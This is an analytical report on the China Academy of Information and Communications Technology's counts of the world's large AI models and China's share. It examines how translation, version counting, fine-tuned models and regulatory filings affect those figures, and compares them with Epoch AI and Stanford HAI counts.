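# China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) counts of the world's large AI models and China's share

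## The published figures and where they come from

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 中国信息通信研究院) is a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its statistics on the digital economy include counts of the large AI models released worldwide. In July 2024 the count was 1,328, with 36 percent from China. A year later it was 3,755, of which 1,509, or about 40 percent, were Chinese. News media in several countries repeated the 2025 figures, often under headlines about Chinese leadership.

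### The institute behind the numbers

CAICT dates its founding to 1957. In a profile on the website of GSA, an association of mobile-network suppliers, it describes itself as "a specialized think-tank for the government" and a development platform for industry. It was previously called the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research, and telecoms long made up much of its work. DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018), a reference series from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, lists CAICT as a key technical certifier in China's trials of 5G mobile networks. CAICT's experts also work on technical standards and have contributed to legislation such as the Cybersecurity Law.

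CAICT also publishes white papers, which DigiChina reads partly as an effort by the ministry to claim a role in important technologies while rival bodies within the party-state also set standards and strategy. DigiChina also says that CAICT's senior staff write articles giving the ministry's view of an industry. CAICT therefore answers to the ministry responsible for developing the industry it measures, though this doesn't make its statistics wrong.

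That ministry also has a practical need for the numbers, because AI is hard to measure. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) reported that the authorities had begun researching how to measure the size of the AI industry and had a preliminary set of indicators. A year later, China Daily (2026) reported that CAICT had led the drafting of two industry standards for use in statistics and policymaking, one to define the AI sector and one to identify AI companies. CAICT's estimate of the industry's size, given in the headline of China Daily's *China's AI industry tops 1.2t yuan in 2025, up 40%* (2026), rests on work of this kind. As the newspaper describes them, neither standard covers what counts as a model.

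### Large models, parameters and versions

A large AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer processes large amounts of data and gradually adjusts these numbers to improve the model's output. The number of parameters is a common measure of a model's size. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告(2025年)* (2026), a research report on the AI industry, gives two examples from the Chinese company Alibaba: Qwen 2.5-32B has about 32.5 billion parameters and Qwen3-Max has about a trillion.

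"Large model" translates the Chinese 大模型 (*da moxing*). The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施(2023-2025年)* (2023), a set of measures to promote such models in the city, uses the term as short for "large-scale pre-trained model". Pre-training is the first, broad round of training, after which a developer can adapt the model to particular uses. The phrase does not specify a minimum number of parameters.

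大模型 is also a wider term than "large language model", the usual English name for a large model that is trained mainly on text and produces text. CAICT's earlier report on AI development, *人工智能发展报告(2024年)* (2024), uses it for both language models and vision models. In its January 2026 report, CAICT also applies the term to models for farming and to a forecasting model that a steelmaker connected to one of its hot-rolling lines to predict how much the metal would widen.

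A version is one released form of a model. Developers often release a model family in several sizes and then update it, so one name can cover many versions. The "32B" in Qwen 2.5-32B, for example, marks the size with about 32 billion parameters. CAICT's list of leading language models has a single entry for "Qwen3", but the same report also discusses Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-Next by name. Counting such a family as one model gives a much lower total than counting each version separately.

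### The 2024 total

CAICT released its Global Digital Economy White Paper on 2 July 2024, at the opening of the Global Digital Economy Conference in Beijing. The model count was one item in a much broader document. *China home to over one-third of world's AI large language models* (2024), an English report by the state news agency Xinhua, also cites the white paper's estimate that the combined digital economy of the United States, China, Germany, Japan and South Korea exceeded $33 trillion in 2023.

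Xinhua reported that there were 1,328 large AI models worldwide and that 36 percent were from China, which ranked second to the United States. It did not give the American share, but China's share and rank imply that it was above 36 percent and no more than 64 percent.

China Daily's *报告:中国人工智能大模型数量全球占比36%* (2024) printed Chinese and English text together, and Xinhua's English translates 人工智能大模型 ("large AI models") as "AI large language models". An English reader would think the 1,328 counts only text models. The Chinese term also covers image, video and industry models, and nothing in the Chinese text narrows it.

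In the Chinese text of China Daily, "first quarter of 2024" refers to the number of AI companies, nearly 30,000 worldwide. The model count comes in the next sentence, which gives no date, though people sometimes attach the first-quarter date to it. Xinhua's English text also separates the date from the model count. The total may describe the end of March 2024 or a date closer to the July release.

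### The 2025 total and its uncertain attribution

The second total came out at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in late July 2025. CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster's English channel, reported in *China tops global AI model count with over 1,500 large models released* (2025), based on Xinhua copy, that 1,509 of the 3,755 large models "launched worldwide to date" were from China, which now ranked first. The words "to date" suggest a running total of releases rather than a count of models still in use.

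It is less clear who did the counting in 2025 than in 2024. CGTN attributes the model total to information presented at the conference and cites CAICT only for the number of companies. Reports that draw on Xinhua also credit the conference, including Chang and Hsiao's *China holds 40% of global AI models but faces rising competitive pressure*, for the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES. The Associated Press of Pakistan's *Number of Chinese large models exceeds 1,500, ranking first worldwide* (2025) carried a Chinese text whose reporter simply "learned" the figures at the conference on 27 July. Yicai Global (2025), the English service of a Shanghai financial news group, attributes both the model and company counts to CAICT. Some foreign outlets also credit CAICT. Mexico Business News' *China Tops AI with 1,509 Models, Aiming to Lead Global AI Rules* (2025) attributes the model total to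 a CAICT report presented at the conference.

CAICT is very probably the source of the 2025 figure. Yicai names it as the source, the model total appeared together with a company total that Xinhua credits to CAICT, and CAICT had published a model total and a company total together a year earlier. But the 2025 figure is harder to trace than the 2024 one, which comes from a white paper with a title and a release date, because neither CGTN nor Yicai names the document it came from.

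The translation slipped again, too. Yicai Global wrote of "large language models", CGTN of "large artificial intelligence (AI) models", for the same 1,509.

### The growth between the two totals

Thirty-six percent of 1,328 is about 478 models. Because the published share is rounded, the true number could be anywhere from 472 to 484, which makes little difference to what follows. The Chinese share in 2025 works out to 40.2 percent.

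| | July 2024 | July 2025 | Increase | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1,328 | 3,755 | 2,427 | 2.8-fold |
| China | about 478 | 1,509 | about 1,031 | 3.2-fold |
| All other countries | about 850 | 2,246 | about 1,396 | 2.6-fold |

If the two counts are comparable, China accounted for about 42 percent of the increase. The world total grew by about six models a day over the thirteen months between the two announcements. If the first count stopped at the end of March 2024, the interval is closer to sixteen months and the rate is about five a day.

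The comparison depends on CAICT having used the same rules both times, and none of the news reports mentions whether it did. The change in China's share is also small compared with the growth in the total. Had China stayed at 36 percent, it would have had about 1,352 models in 2025 instead of 1,509, a difference of some 157 models. A modest change in how CAICT counts versions could produce or erase that difference.

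China's rise from second place to first is weaker evidence of a shift than it sounds. The American share was above 36 percent in 2024 and no higher than China's 40.2 percent in 2025. It could therefore have fallen a lot, fallen a little, or even risen slightly while China's rose faster.

### CAICT's counts of companies

CAICT also counts the world's AI companies, and China's share of them has hardly changed. *Almost One Sixth of World's AI Firms Are Chinese, Report Says* (Tong, 2026) gives the most exact figures, from a CAICT report with data to September 2025. In the table, the Chinese number for 2024 and the world number for 2026 are calculated from the published shares.

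| Date | AI companies worldwide | In China | China's share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | nearly 30,000 | about 4,500 | 15% | Xinhua |
| Announced July 2025 | over 35,000 | over 5,100 | about 15% | Yicai Global |
| September 2025 | 37,664 | 6,003 | almost 16% | Tong |
| June 2026 | about 44,000 | over 6,600 | 15% | China Daily |

The United States had 34 percent of the companies in early 2024 and about 36 percent (13,725) in September 2025. The Chinese number rises from 5,100 in a July 2025 announcement to 6,003 in a count dated September 2025. An increase of about 900 in two months is large, so the July figure was probably already some months old, or CAICT had changed what it accepted as an AI company.

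CAICT's counts show more large models per AI company in China than elsewhere. In 2024 there were about 11 Chinese large models for every 100 Chinese AI companies, and about 3 for every 100 companies elsewhere. By July 2025 the ratios were roughly 30 and 7.5. Three explanations fit the published totals. Chinese companies may release more models each. China may have more universities and public institutes that build models but aren't counted as companies. Or CAICT, which is based in Beijing, may count a larger share of the models that Chinese developers release.

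CAICT also counts AI "unicorns", private start-ups worth at least a billion dollars. China had 71 of the world's 271 in July 2025, or 26 percent, according to CGTN. The later CAICT report that Tong describes counts 286 unicorns worldwide, 55 of them working on large language models. It puts China's share of the global AI market at 10.6 percent and the American share at 18.5 percent. Within about a year, CAICT's statistics thus gave China 40 percent of the world's large AI models, 26 percent of AI unicorns, 16 percent of AI companies and 11 percent of AI sales.

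### No newer worldwide total

As of August 2026, the July 2025 figure was still the latest known worldwide total. CAICT's January 2026 industry report counts more than 6,000 Chinese AI companies at the end of 2025 but gives no worldwide total of models. The August 2026 figures in China Daily update the number of companies and the size of the industry but do not include a count of models.

News reports have since cited other figures in place of the CAICT count. On the eve of the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, *中国大模型进化* (吕, 2026) reported that exhibitors would show 261 large models. Days later, an official of the ministry said that China's open-source models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times worldwide, according to *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (Global Times, 2026). A download total measures uptake, and a few popular models could account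 for most of it.

The January report contains one remark that bears on the count. CAICT writes that the number of base models, the general-purpose models that other developers build on, keeps converging, and that markedly fewer companies still develop them and release new ones regularly. This seems at odds with the world total, which had nearly tripled by the previous summer. Both can be true if most of the 3,755 models are something other than base models, such as adaptations for a single industry or further versions of models already on the list.

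## How a model comes to be counted

A count of the world's AI models depends heavily on what it includes, as two other CAICT statistics show. In December 2024, CAICT reported that developers worldwide had launched or updated nearly a hundred base models since the start of the year. In January 2026, it reported that Chinese hosting platforms, where developers share models for download, held 405,000 models. CAICT said this was 18 percent of the number on Hugging Face, an American platform and the largest of its kind, which implies that Hugging Face held about 2.25 million. TechInsights' *Global AI Model Trends 2025* (2025), a consultancy's analysis of Hugging Face, projected a similar 2.5 million for the end of 2025.

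The worldwide total of 3,755 is far from either end. Even if all of those models were on Hugging Face, they would make up fewer than two in every thousand models there. Most uploads are presumably minor, such as a student's experiment or a copy of a well-known model compressed to fit on a laptop, and the total excludes nearly all of them.

CAICT publishes its rules for some statistics. A footnote to the base-model figure cites release announcements by leading companies and Stanford's Ecosystem Graphs, a catalogue of AI models and the datasets and products connected to them. Another footnote says that an estimate of how much customers use large models through cloud services excludes the cloud companies' own use. No such note has been found for the counts of 1,328 and 3,755. The news reports and the January 2026 report have none, but the 2024 white paper may well contain one.

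The main remaining evidence is how CAICT uses the term "large model" in other contexts. This evidence is weak, because someone writing a chapter on computer vision isn't thinking about how to count models.

### How large is large

CAICT gives no minimum size for the models in its totals, but its other writing suggests that any minimum is low. The December 2024 report's chapter on large language models discusses MiniCPM-2.4B, a model with 2.4 billion parameters from the Chinese start-up ModelBest. The same report's leading example of a large vision model is Google's Vision Transformer of 2020. The largest version that Google described that year had 632 million parameters, so a minimum of one billion would exclude it.

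The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, part of the Ministry of Science and Technology, did set a minimum of one billion parameters when it published a map of the country's large models in May 2023. It found at least 79 models above that size, according to Asia News Network's *China making headway in large-scale AI models* (2023), and more than 14 provincial-level regions had contributed to developing such models. A month earlier, Ding and Xiao (2023) had studied a sample of 26 Chinese models in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, without trying to list them all.

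The number of Chinese models rose from 79 in May 2023 to about 478 in CAICT's July 2024 count. Much of that growth was real, because Chinese companies rushed to compete with ChatGPT in 2023. A lower minimum size could account for some of the rest. TechInsights found that 52 percent of models on Hugging Face had fewer than one billion parameters and nearly 70 percent had fewer than three billion. A minimum size would probably exclude a smaller share of a selective list like CAICT's, because many of the tiny models on Hugging Face are experiments that CAICT would never have listed.

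A size limit is also hard to apply evenly. Developers of the most capable models increasingly withhold parameter counts, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The flagship models of companies such as OpenAI and Google are undoubtedly large, but outsiders can only guess the size of the cheaper "mini" versions sold alongside them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, however, can count its parameters.

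### One family or fourteen models

How to count versions probably matters more than size. Alibaba released the Qwen2.5 family in September 2024 as open-weight models in seven sizes, from half a billion to 72 billion parameters. Each size came in two forms. The base form comes directly from pre-training and continues whatever text it receives. The instruction-tuned form has had further training to answer questions and carry out requests. Qwen2.5 could therefore count as one model, seven or fourteen, not including its specialized models for programming and mathematics.

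American developers that sell closed models have fewer releases to count. Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024 in three tiers (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) and sells only the tuned form of each. Meta, also American, released Llama 3.1 with open weights in three sizes, each in a base and a tuned form. The table pairs Qwen2.5 with each American family.

| Counting rule | Qwen2.5 | Claude 3 | Llama 3.1 | China's share, Qwen2.5 and Claude 3 | China's share, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 |
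|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per family | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| One per size | 7 | 3 | 3 | 70% | 70% |
| Base and tuned forms separate | 14 | 3 | 6 | 82% | 70% |

In the comparison with Claude 3, changing only the counting rule raises the Chinese share from half to more than four-fifths. In the comparison with Llama 3.1, counting base and tuned forms separately makes no difference, because Meta also publishes both. A fine-grained count therefore favours developers of any nationality that publish open families in many sizes. It raises China's share to the extent that Chinese companies release more of their models this way.

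The gap remains over a longer period. *中国AI産業の発展現状と将来展望* (邵, 2026), a set of Japanese slides on China's AI industry, lists the main Claude releases from March 2023 to May 2025. They come to nine models if Claude 3 counts as three, still fewer than the fourteen in one generation of Qwen.

If the 2025 list contained twenty Chinese model families with fourteen entries each, merging each family into a single entry would remove 260 entries and cut China's share from 40 percent to 36, its 2024 level. The real effect would be smaller because the same rule would also merge American and European families.

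There is some evidence that CAICT counts each generation of a model separately, but whether it also counts each size separately is unknown. Its base-model figure covers updated models as well as new ones, which suggests that generations are counted separately. A table of language models in its December 2024 report also has separate rows for Qwen, Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5, and for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, but only one row for all sizes of Qwen-2.5 and one for both OpenAI's o1 and o1 mini. The table is weaker evidence because it compares how much text each model can take in at once, which doesn't require listing every size.

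Other compilers list versions separately. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, has a page for a single size of Qwen2.5's programming branch, *Qwen2.5-Coder-32B*. Another page, *Kimi K2 (Jul 2025)*, includes the month of release, which distinguishes that version of the Chinese company Moonshot's model from any later one with the same name. Hosting platforms make finer distinctions. ModelScope, Alibaba's platform, gives every upload its own identifier, and the documentation for ms-swift, a toolkit for training such models, has a row for Qwen-1.8B-Chat, the chat form of one small early Qwen model. A compiler who took names from such a platform would by default count every size and form separately.

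### Copies and industry models

Most developers who want a model for a particular job fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples from, say, law or medicine. This costs far less than training a model from scratch. If fine-tuned models count, the total can grow very quickly.

Leaving out fine-tuned models would cut Beijing's total by 54 percent. Chinese regulators require developers to file generative AI services that they offer to the public, and the city had 201 models on file in January 2026. Developers had built 92 of them independently and made the other 109 by fine-tuning models already on file, according to Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026). If China's 1,509 models had the same mix, only about 690 would remain without the fine-tuned ones. The true number might be lower,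 since many of the companies that train their own base models are based in Beijing, and other cities probably rely more on fine-tuning.

CAICT does not state whether fine-tuned models count. The January 2026 report mentions Lawyer-LLaMA and EduChat, which developers derived from open models for use in law and education, but it calls them "tools". This might mean that CAICT doesn't regard them as separate models, though one word is weak evidence. A rule excluding copies would also be hard to enforce. In its discussion of cheating on performance tests, CAICT notes that detecting a repackaged model, one that a developer passes off as its own, still depends on watermarks in the original.

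CAICT listed nearly a hundred new or updated base models for 2024, but its count of large models grew by about 2,400 in the year to July 2025. Counting every size and form of each base model separately would explain some of the difference, but it would take an average of about 24 versions per model, and even Qwen2.5 had only fourteen releases. Fine-tuned models, industry models or both must make up a large part of the total, unless CAICT's list of base models was very incomplete.

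CAICT almost certainly counts industry models, since it uses the term "large model" to include them. It reports that State Grid, the national electricity company, uses an industry model for more than 600 kinds of task, and that a single Chinese platform hosts 78 industry models from state-owned enterprises. In Beijing, 80 of the filed models were for particular industries and 121 were for general use. If the same proportion held for the 1,509 models, about 600 would be industry models. Many of these could also be fine-tuned models, so the overlap between the two groups is unknown.

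### What "released" means

The 2025 total covers models that developers had "released", which could mean putting the weights online, opening a service to customers, publishing a research paper or holding a press conference. CAICT used companies' release announcements as a source for its base-model figure, which suggests that an announcement might be enough for a model to be counted.

The difference matters most for universities. 邵 cites market research in which companies alone developed 45 percent of China's generative large models, universities and research institutes 37 percent, and joint projects 18 percent. A university team may publish a paper and some code without running a service, or may run a service that outsiders can't use. A Peking University form for registering models on campus records whether a model is in development, in testing or in service, and whether its users are the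 developers, one department, the whole campus or the public. A count based on announcements could include a model at any of these stages.

It is also unclear how long a model stays on the list. The words "to date" suggest that the 2025 figure is a running total. If so, it still includes the first Qwen model of 2023, and it can't fall when companies abandon their models. The 2024 wording is less clear. In the Chinese text in China Daily, the number of large models "had reached" 1,328, which could mean all releases so far or only the models still available. If CAICT excluded retired models in 2024 but included them in 2025, that change accounts for part of the apparent growth.

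An old running total is also easy to mistake for a current one. *AI大模型* (星空下的烤包子, 2026), an investment column from October 2026, gives 1,509 as the number of Chinese models released by July 2026, but that figure is from July 2025.

### Which country a model belongs to

Unlike some compilers, CAICT has not explained how it assigns models to countries. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019*, a chart of models trained with very large amounts of computing, assigns each model to a country by the location of the main organisation its authors belong to.

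Assigning a model to a country works well when one company trained it from scratch, but it is harder when the model was fine-tuned from another country's model. Lawyer-LLaMA, for example, is a Chinese legal model built on Llama, from the American company Meta. It has become much more common for developers outside China to build on Chinese models. CAICT reports that models built on Chinese open-weight models rose from 10 percent of fine-tuned models in February 2024 to 60 percent in August 2025, and many of their developers must be outside China.

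If CAICT's list had included fine-tuned models and assigned them to the country of their base model, China's share would have risen steeply over that period. It rose from 36 to 40 percent, which fits better with a rule based on the developer's location, or with a list that has few fine-tuned models from outside China.

邵's slides give the American share in 2024, which the news reports left out. Citing CAICT's white paper, they put it at 44 percent, or about 584 models. That leaves 20 percent, about 266 models, for all countries other than the United States and China. The count may have missed some of those countries' models, because a list broad enough to include a Chinese mining company's model ought to include many from German, Japanese and Korean industry too, and a compiler in Beijing would hear about fewer of them. It is also possible that other countries had so few.

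China ranked first in July 2025 with 40.2 percent, so the American share must have fallen from 44 percent to below that, provided that CAICT counted in the same way both times.

### The regulator's count

Filings are a second official measure of how many models China has. Beijing Daily reported that Beijing had 201 filed models in January 2026, 30 percent of the national total, which implies about 670 nationwide. That is less than half of the 1,509 announced nearly six months earlier.

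Most of the difference probably comes from what the law covers. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. A bank's internal assistant or a laboratory's unreleased prototype therefore needs no filing. A model that predicts the width of hot-rolled steel is also outside the rules, because it doesn't generate content for the public. A developer that posts its model's weights online without running a service may also have nothing to file.

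The regulator also counts services, which don't correspond one-to-one with models. 邵 reproduces a 2024 list of early filings that includes Baidu's chatbot, Xiaomi's voice assistant and a recruitment site's tool for improving CVs. DeepSeek has a single entry for its chat service, though the same slides list four DeepSeek models released between November 2023 and January 2025.

Products that run on someone else's filed model go through a separate registration. Beijing had 147 of these registrations in January 2026. Together with Beijing's filed models, they made up 35 percent of the national total for both categories, so the country had roughly 990 entries, about 320 of them product registrations. Counting both categories gives a total about 50 percent higher than counting filed models alone.

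Filings have since grown, reaching 988 by July 2026 according to 星空下的烤包子, though that column repeats a year-old model total and is not the best authority. Filings are easier to check than CAICT's total. Each has a number, a date and a responsible organisation, and Peking University's form has fields for these details when a campus project builds on a filed model. An outsider can look up an entry and argue about whether it belongs, whereas the reports of CAICT's 1,509 models did not include a list of names.

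## How Epoch AI and Stanford count, and why their shares differ

Anyone can download Epoch AI's database and look up each entry, along with notes on how the group made its estimates. The database documents 3,731 models. This is close to CAICT's 3,755 only by coincidence, because Epoch's records go back to the learning machines of the 1950s and include many programs far too small to be called a 大模型 (large model).

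The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), takes its national model counts from Epoch. The two best-known Western counts therefore use the same records but select different models from them.

### What gets onto Epoch's lists

Epoch AI sets loose conditions for entry to its database, with no minimum model size. The documentation page *Inclusion* requires reliable evidence that the model exists and matters to machine learning. The model must also learn from data, and somebody must have trained it.

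Epoch marks 1,128 of the 3,731 models, or 30 percent, as notable. A model needs to meet only one of these criteria:

- It improved on the best known result on a recognised benchmark, a standard test for comparing models.
- Other researchers have cited it very often. The bar was 1,000 citations in the September 2025 version of Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, and the current criteria put it at 5,000.
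- It has had more than a million monthly users.
- It has historical significance.
- Its training cost more than a million dollars at 2023 prices. An alternative bar is 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model trained to date.

Epoch calls a model large-scale if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Our World in Data says that much training costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The notable and large-scale lists overlap, but neither contains the other. A famous program from the 1990s can be notable even if it used very little computing, and a model that hardly anyone has cited or used can be large-scale.

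Epoch can list versions of one model family separately, as its pages for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Kimi K2 show, but it is less clear whether it adds every size or only those it has a reason to record.

### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and developers often don't report it plainly, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*. When they do, Epoch uses their figure. Otherwise it has two main methods. One estimates compute from the number of chips, their speed, the length of training and the fraction of the chips' capacity in use. The other uses the model's design and training data, which for most language models gives about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text.

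The second method shows how low the large-scale threshold has become. Alibaba says it trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens. At that amount, the 1.5-billion-parameter version, which is small enough to run on a phone, would need about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP (6 × 1.5 billion × 18 trillion) and would qualify as large-scale. Only the half-billion version, at about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, would fall short, so six of the family's seven sizes would qualify.

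If a developer discloses too little for either method, Epoch can roughly infer compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. Epoch labels its estimates "confident" (within a factor of 3), "likely" (within a factor of 10) or "speculative" (within a factor of 30). The true value behind a speculative estimate of 10^23 could be anywhere from about 3 × 10^21 to 3 × 10^24. Bachler (2026) pointed out in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that most compute figures for notable models are indirect estimates of this sort, and only a minority come from the developers.

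A model with no usable compute estimate doesn't appear in the country count, however capable it is. Epoch keeps a separate table for models that plausibly passed the threshold but whose compute it can't confirm, and Our World in Data warns that some secretive models may be missing altogether. For an analysis in January 2025, Epoch AI had to infer compute for 11 models of particular interest, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but left those estimates out of the database as too speculative. Such omissions probably lower the American share, because the leading American companies disclose so little, while a Chinese developer that publishes a model's weights and the size of its training data gives Epoch most of what it needs to estimate compute.

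### Large-scale models by country

Epoch AI reports on its page about large-scale models that over half of them come from the United States and a quarter from China, whose share has been growing. It counts 45 models from the European Union and 42 from the United Kingdom. Its figure for China seems to conflict seriously with CAICT's 40 percent.

The data table on the same page doesn't support those shares. Its last British entry, for early September 2025, is 453, which can't be the number of British models. The figures make sense only as running totals from a stacked chart, with each country's figure including those below it. Subtracting each figure from the next gives 169 models from China, 151 from the United States, 63 from developers in more than one country, 9 from the United Kingdom alone and 61 from other single countries. Of these 453 models, China's share is 37 percent and the American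 share is 33 percent.

The text conflicts with the table however joint models are credited. Even if all 63 joint models had an American developer, the United States would have only 214 models, or 47 percent. China is well above a quarter on its solo models alone. Its share in the table was 4 of 45 models in January 2023 and passed a quarter that October. Epoch most likely kept an old sentence after the data changed, though the table could also be wrong.

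If the table is right, Epoch and CAICT agree surprisingly well on China's share, given that CAICT's list was more than eight times as long. Between July 2024 and July 2025, China's share rose from 32 to 37 percent of Epoch's large-scale models and from 36 to 40 percent of CAICT's total. China accounted for 44 percent of that year's increase in Epoch's count and about 42 percent of the increase in CAICT's.

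### Notable models in the AI Index

For 2025, Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models worldwide, including 50 from the United States (53 percent), 30 from China (32 percent) and 5 from South Korea. The data are a snapshot of Epoch's records from 12 February 2026, and Stanford HAI cautions that the collection is hand-picked and not a census.

OpenAI had 19 models on the list, more than a third of the American total, while Google had 12 and Alibaba 11. OpenAI would be very unlikely to have reached 19 in a year if Epoch counted each model family only once. Industry produced 87 of the 95 models on its own and academia produced one, so nearly all of the Chinese university models in 邵's figures must be missing from Stanford's count.

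The previous edition of the AI Index counted 40 notable American models for 2024, 15 Chinese and 3 French (Bett, 2025, *Number of notable AI models by select geographic areas, 2024*). Stanford HAI writes in the newer edition that releases fell in every major area in 2025, so in the current data the 2024 figures must be above 30 for China and above 50 for the United States. The Next Web (2026) compared the 15 from the previous edition with the 30 from the newer one and wrongly reported that China's count had doubled.

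The difference arises because Epoch keeps adding older models to its database after Stanford has published. China's count for 2024 more than doubled, from 15 to at least 31, while the American count rose from 40 to at least 51. Changes in the notability criteria may have contributed, but the pattern is what one would expect if Epoch learns of Chinese models later than American ones. The count for the newest year in any edition is therefore likely to be too low, especially for China. The earlier edition also showed a fall in its latest year.

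### Models made in more than one country

Epoch AI has classified models built jointly by Chinese and foreign developers in two ways. In its large-scale count, it would put a model built by a university in Beijing and a company in California in a separate "Multinational" class and credit neither country. In its January 2025 analysis of Chinese computing, it would have labelled the same model Chinese, because one developer with headquarters in China was enough. The decimals in the table, such as 107.67 Chinese models at the start of 2025, come from interpolation, not from splitting models between countries.

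Stanford HAI credits a model to every country where at least one author's institution is based. Our World in Data does the same with Epoch's large-scale models, so its national figures can add up to more than the number of models.

Epoch also assigns an international company's models to the country where the company is headquartered, so a model built by Microsoft's Beijing laboratory alone would count as American.

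### The counts side by side

The cumulative rows include every model up to the date given, but the Stanford row covers a single year, so its total and shares can't be compared directly with the others. Epoch's large-scale count has two rows because its text and its data give different figures.

| Who counts | Threshold | Versions | Period | World total | US share | China share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
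| CAICT, July 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | Probably cumulative | 1,328 | 44% | 36% |
| CAICT, July 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Cumulative | 3,755 | Below 40% | 40% |
| Epoch AI, all models with a date and compute figure | Documented and trained | Sizes can have separate entries | Cumulative to January 2025 | 2,233 | Not given | 22% |
| Epoch AI, large-scale models, data table | Over 10^23 FLOP | Sizes can have separate entries | Cumulative to September 2025 | 453 | 33%, plus a part of the 14% that are multinational | 37% |
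| Epoch AI, large-scale models, text | Over 10^23 FLOP | Sizes can have separate entries | Cumulative, date not given | Not given | Over half | A quarter |
| Stanford HAI, notable models | Any one notability criterion | As in Epoch's data | 2025 only | 95 | 53% | 32% |

China's share of the whole database is low, at 22 percent, partly because the database includes decades of research from before China was a major producer of models.

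### Where the gap comes from

Much of the gap between 40 percent and a quarter probably comes from an out-of-date sentence. Using the data table instead reduces the gap to about three percentage points, which ordinary differences in counting rules could easily produce.

The treatment of multinational models could explain the difference by itself. If CAICT leaves them out or doesn't treat them as a separate category, its figure for China should be compared with China's share of Epoch's single-country models, which is 43 percent. The same treatment may explain why CAICT's American share for 2024, 44 percent, looks high. It falls between the 31 percent of Epoch's large-scale models that the United States had alone in July 2024 and the 49 percent it would have had if every multinational model were counted as American.

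The size threshold seems to matter less than one might expect. If CAICT's July 2025 list included all 440 models in Epoch's table at the time, 162 of them Chinese, then the other 3,315 models on CAICT's list were 41 percent Chinese. That is only slightly above the 37 percent share in Epoch's table, even though the other models would include the small and specialised ones that Epoch leaves out. The overlap is a guess, since only one of the two lists is public, but the result counts against the idea that CAICT reached 40 percent mainly by including many minor Chinese models.

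Testing for other differences would require CAICT's list. These include how CAICT treats versions and fine-tuned models and how it covers countries other than the United States and China. Epoch removed separately fine-tuned models from its January 2025 analysis but doesn't mention doing so for its large-scale count. The close match between the two shares doesn't prove that CAICT's rules are sound, because errors in opposite directions could cancel out.

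The larger difference is between the long lists of models and the list of notable ones. Epoch added about 123 large-scale models to its table between the start of 2025 and early September. Half of them were Chinese and a third American. Among notable models for 2025, 53 percent were American and 32 percent Chinese. Both sets of figures come from Epoch's records and cover roughly the same months, so most of the reversal must come from how the models were selected.

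### Do the Western counts miss Chinese models?

Selection by notability has probably worked against Chinese models. Papers that researchers outside China read, which are mostly in English, get more citations. A benchmark counts as "recognised" only if the compilers know it. User numbers for a Chinese app may appear only in Chinese-language media. Unless a model is expensive enough to qualify on cost, its chances of being included depend heavily on whether English-speaking researchers have heard of it.

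Epoch AI writes that models from China "have been less likely to be notable historically", but acknowledges that its coverage of them may still be worse because its staff find it harder to discover models through Chinese documents and websites. Part of its routine search for new models is automated and uses Google, which is weak at finding announcements that appear only on Chinese platforms.

Epoch has tried to correct for this by searching non-English media and leaderboards, especially Chinese sources, when compiling its large-scale list. The threshold for that list is also numerical and doesn't depend on a model's reputation. The list is therefore the better of Epoch's two for comparing how many models each country produces, at least where developers disclose enough for their models to be included.

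But bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The large-scale list's threshold of 10^23 FLOP lets in many modest models, which again favours countries that release families of open models in many sizes. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified just over 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold. They made up only about 7 percent of the list, and each counts the same as a model that cost a few hundred thousand dollars to train. A list of notable models leaves out many of the cheap ones, and some of the Chinese models it omits are surely minor by any standard.

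Epoch's January 2025 study of Chinese computing avoided the notability problem by using the wider database, which then held 485 Chinese models and 1,748 others with a known date and compute. Epoch removed separately fine-tuned models, such as Google's medical model Med-PaLM, to avoid counting the same training twice. It then kept each model that was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out, ranking China and the rest of the world separately. Of these, 49 Chinese models and 60 others handled language, alone or with other kinds of data.

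Poor coverage matters less for comparing the leading models, because the models trained with the most compute are hard to overlook. Training compute among the leading Chinese models had grown about 2.9-fold a year since late 2021, against 4.8-fold for the rest of the world. At that rate, China's leading models would have needed about two more years to reach the level that the others had in January 2025, which implies that they were using roughly an eighth as much compute. When Epoch fitted the Chinese trend differently, it got growth of 3.5-fold a year and a delay of about a year and a half.

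## What the figures show about US–China parity

CAICT's totals support the claim that China had released the most large models by July 2025. Some of the coverage turned this into a claim that China led in AI as a whole. Parity between the United States and China could mean that their best models are equally capable, that people use their models equally, or that they have similar amounts of money and computing power, but the totals don't measure any of these.

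### From "model count" to "dominance"

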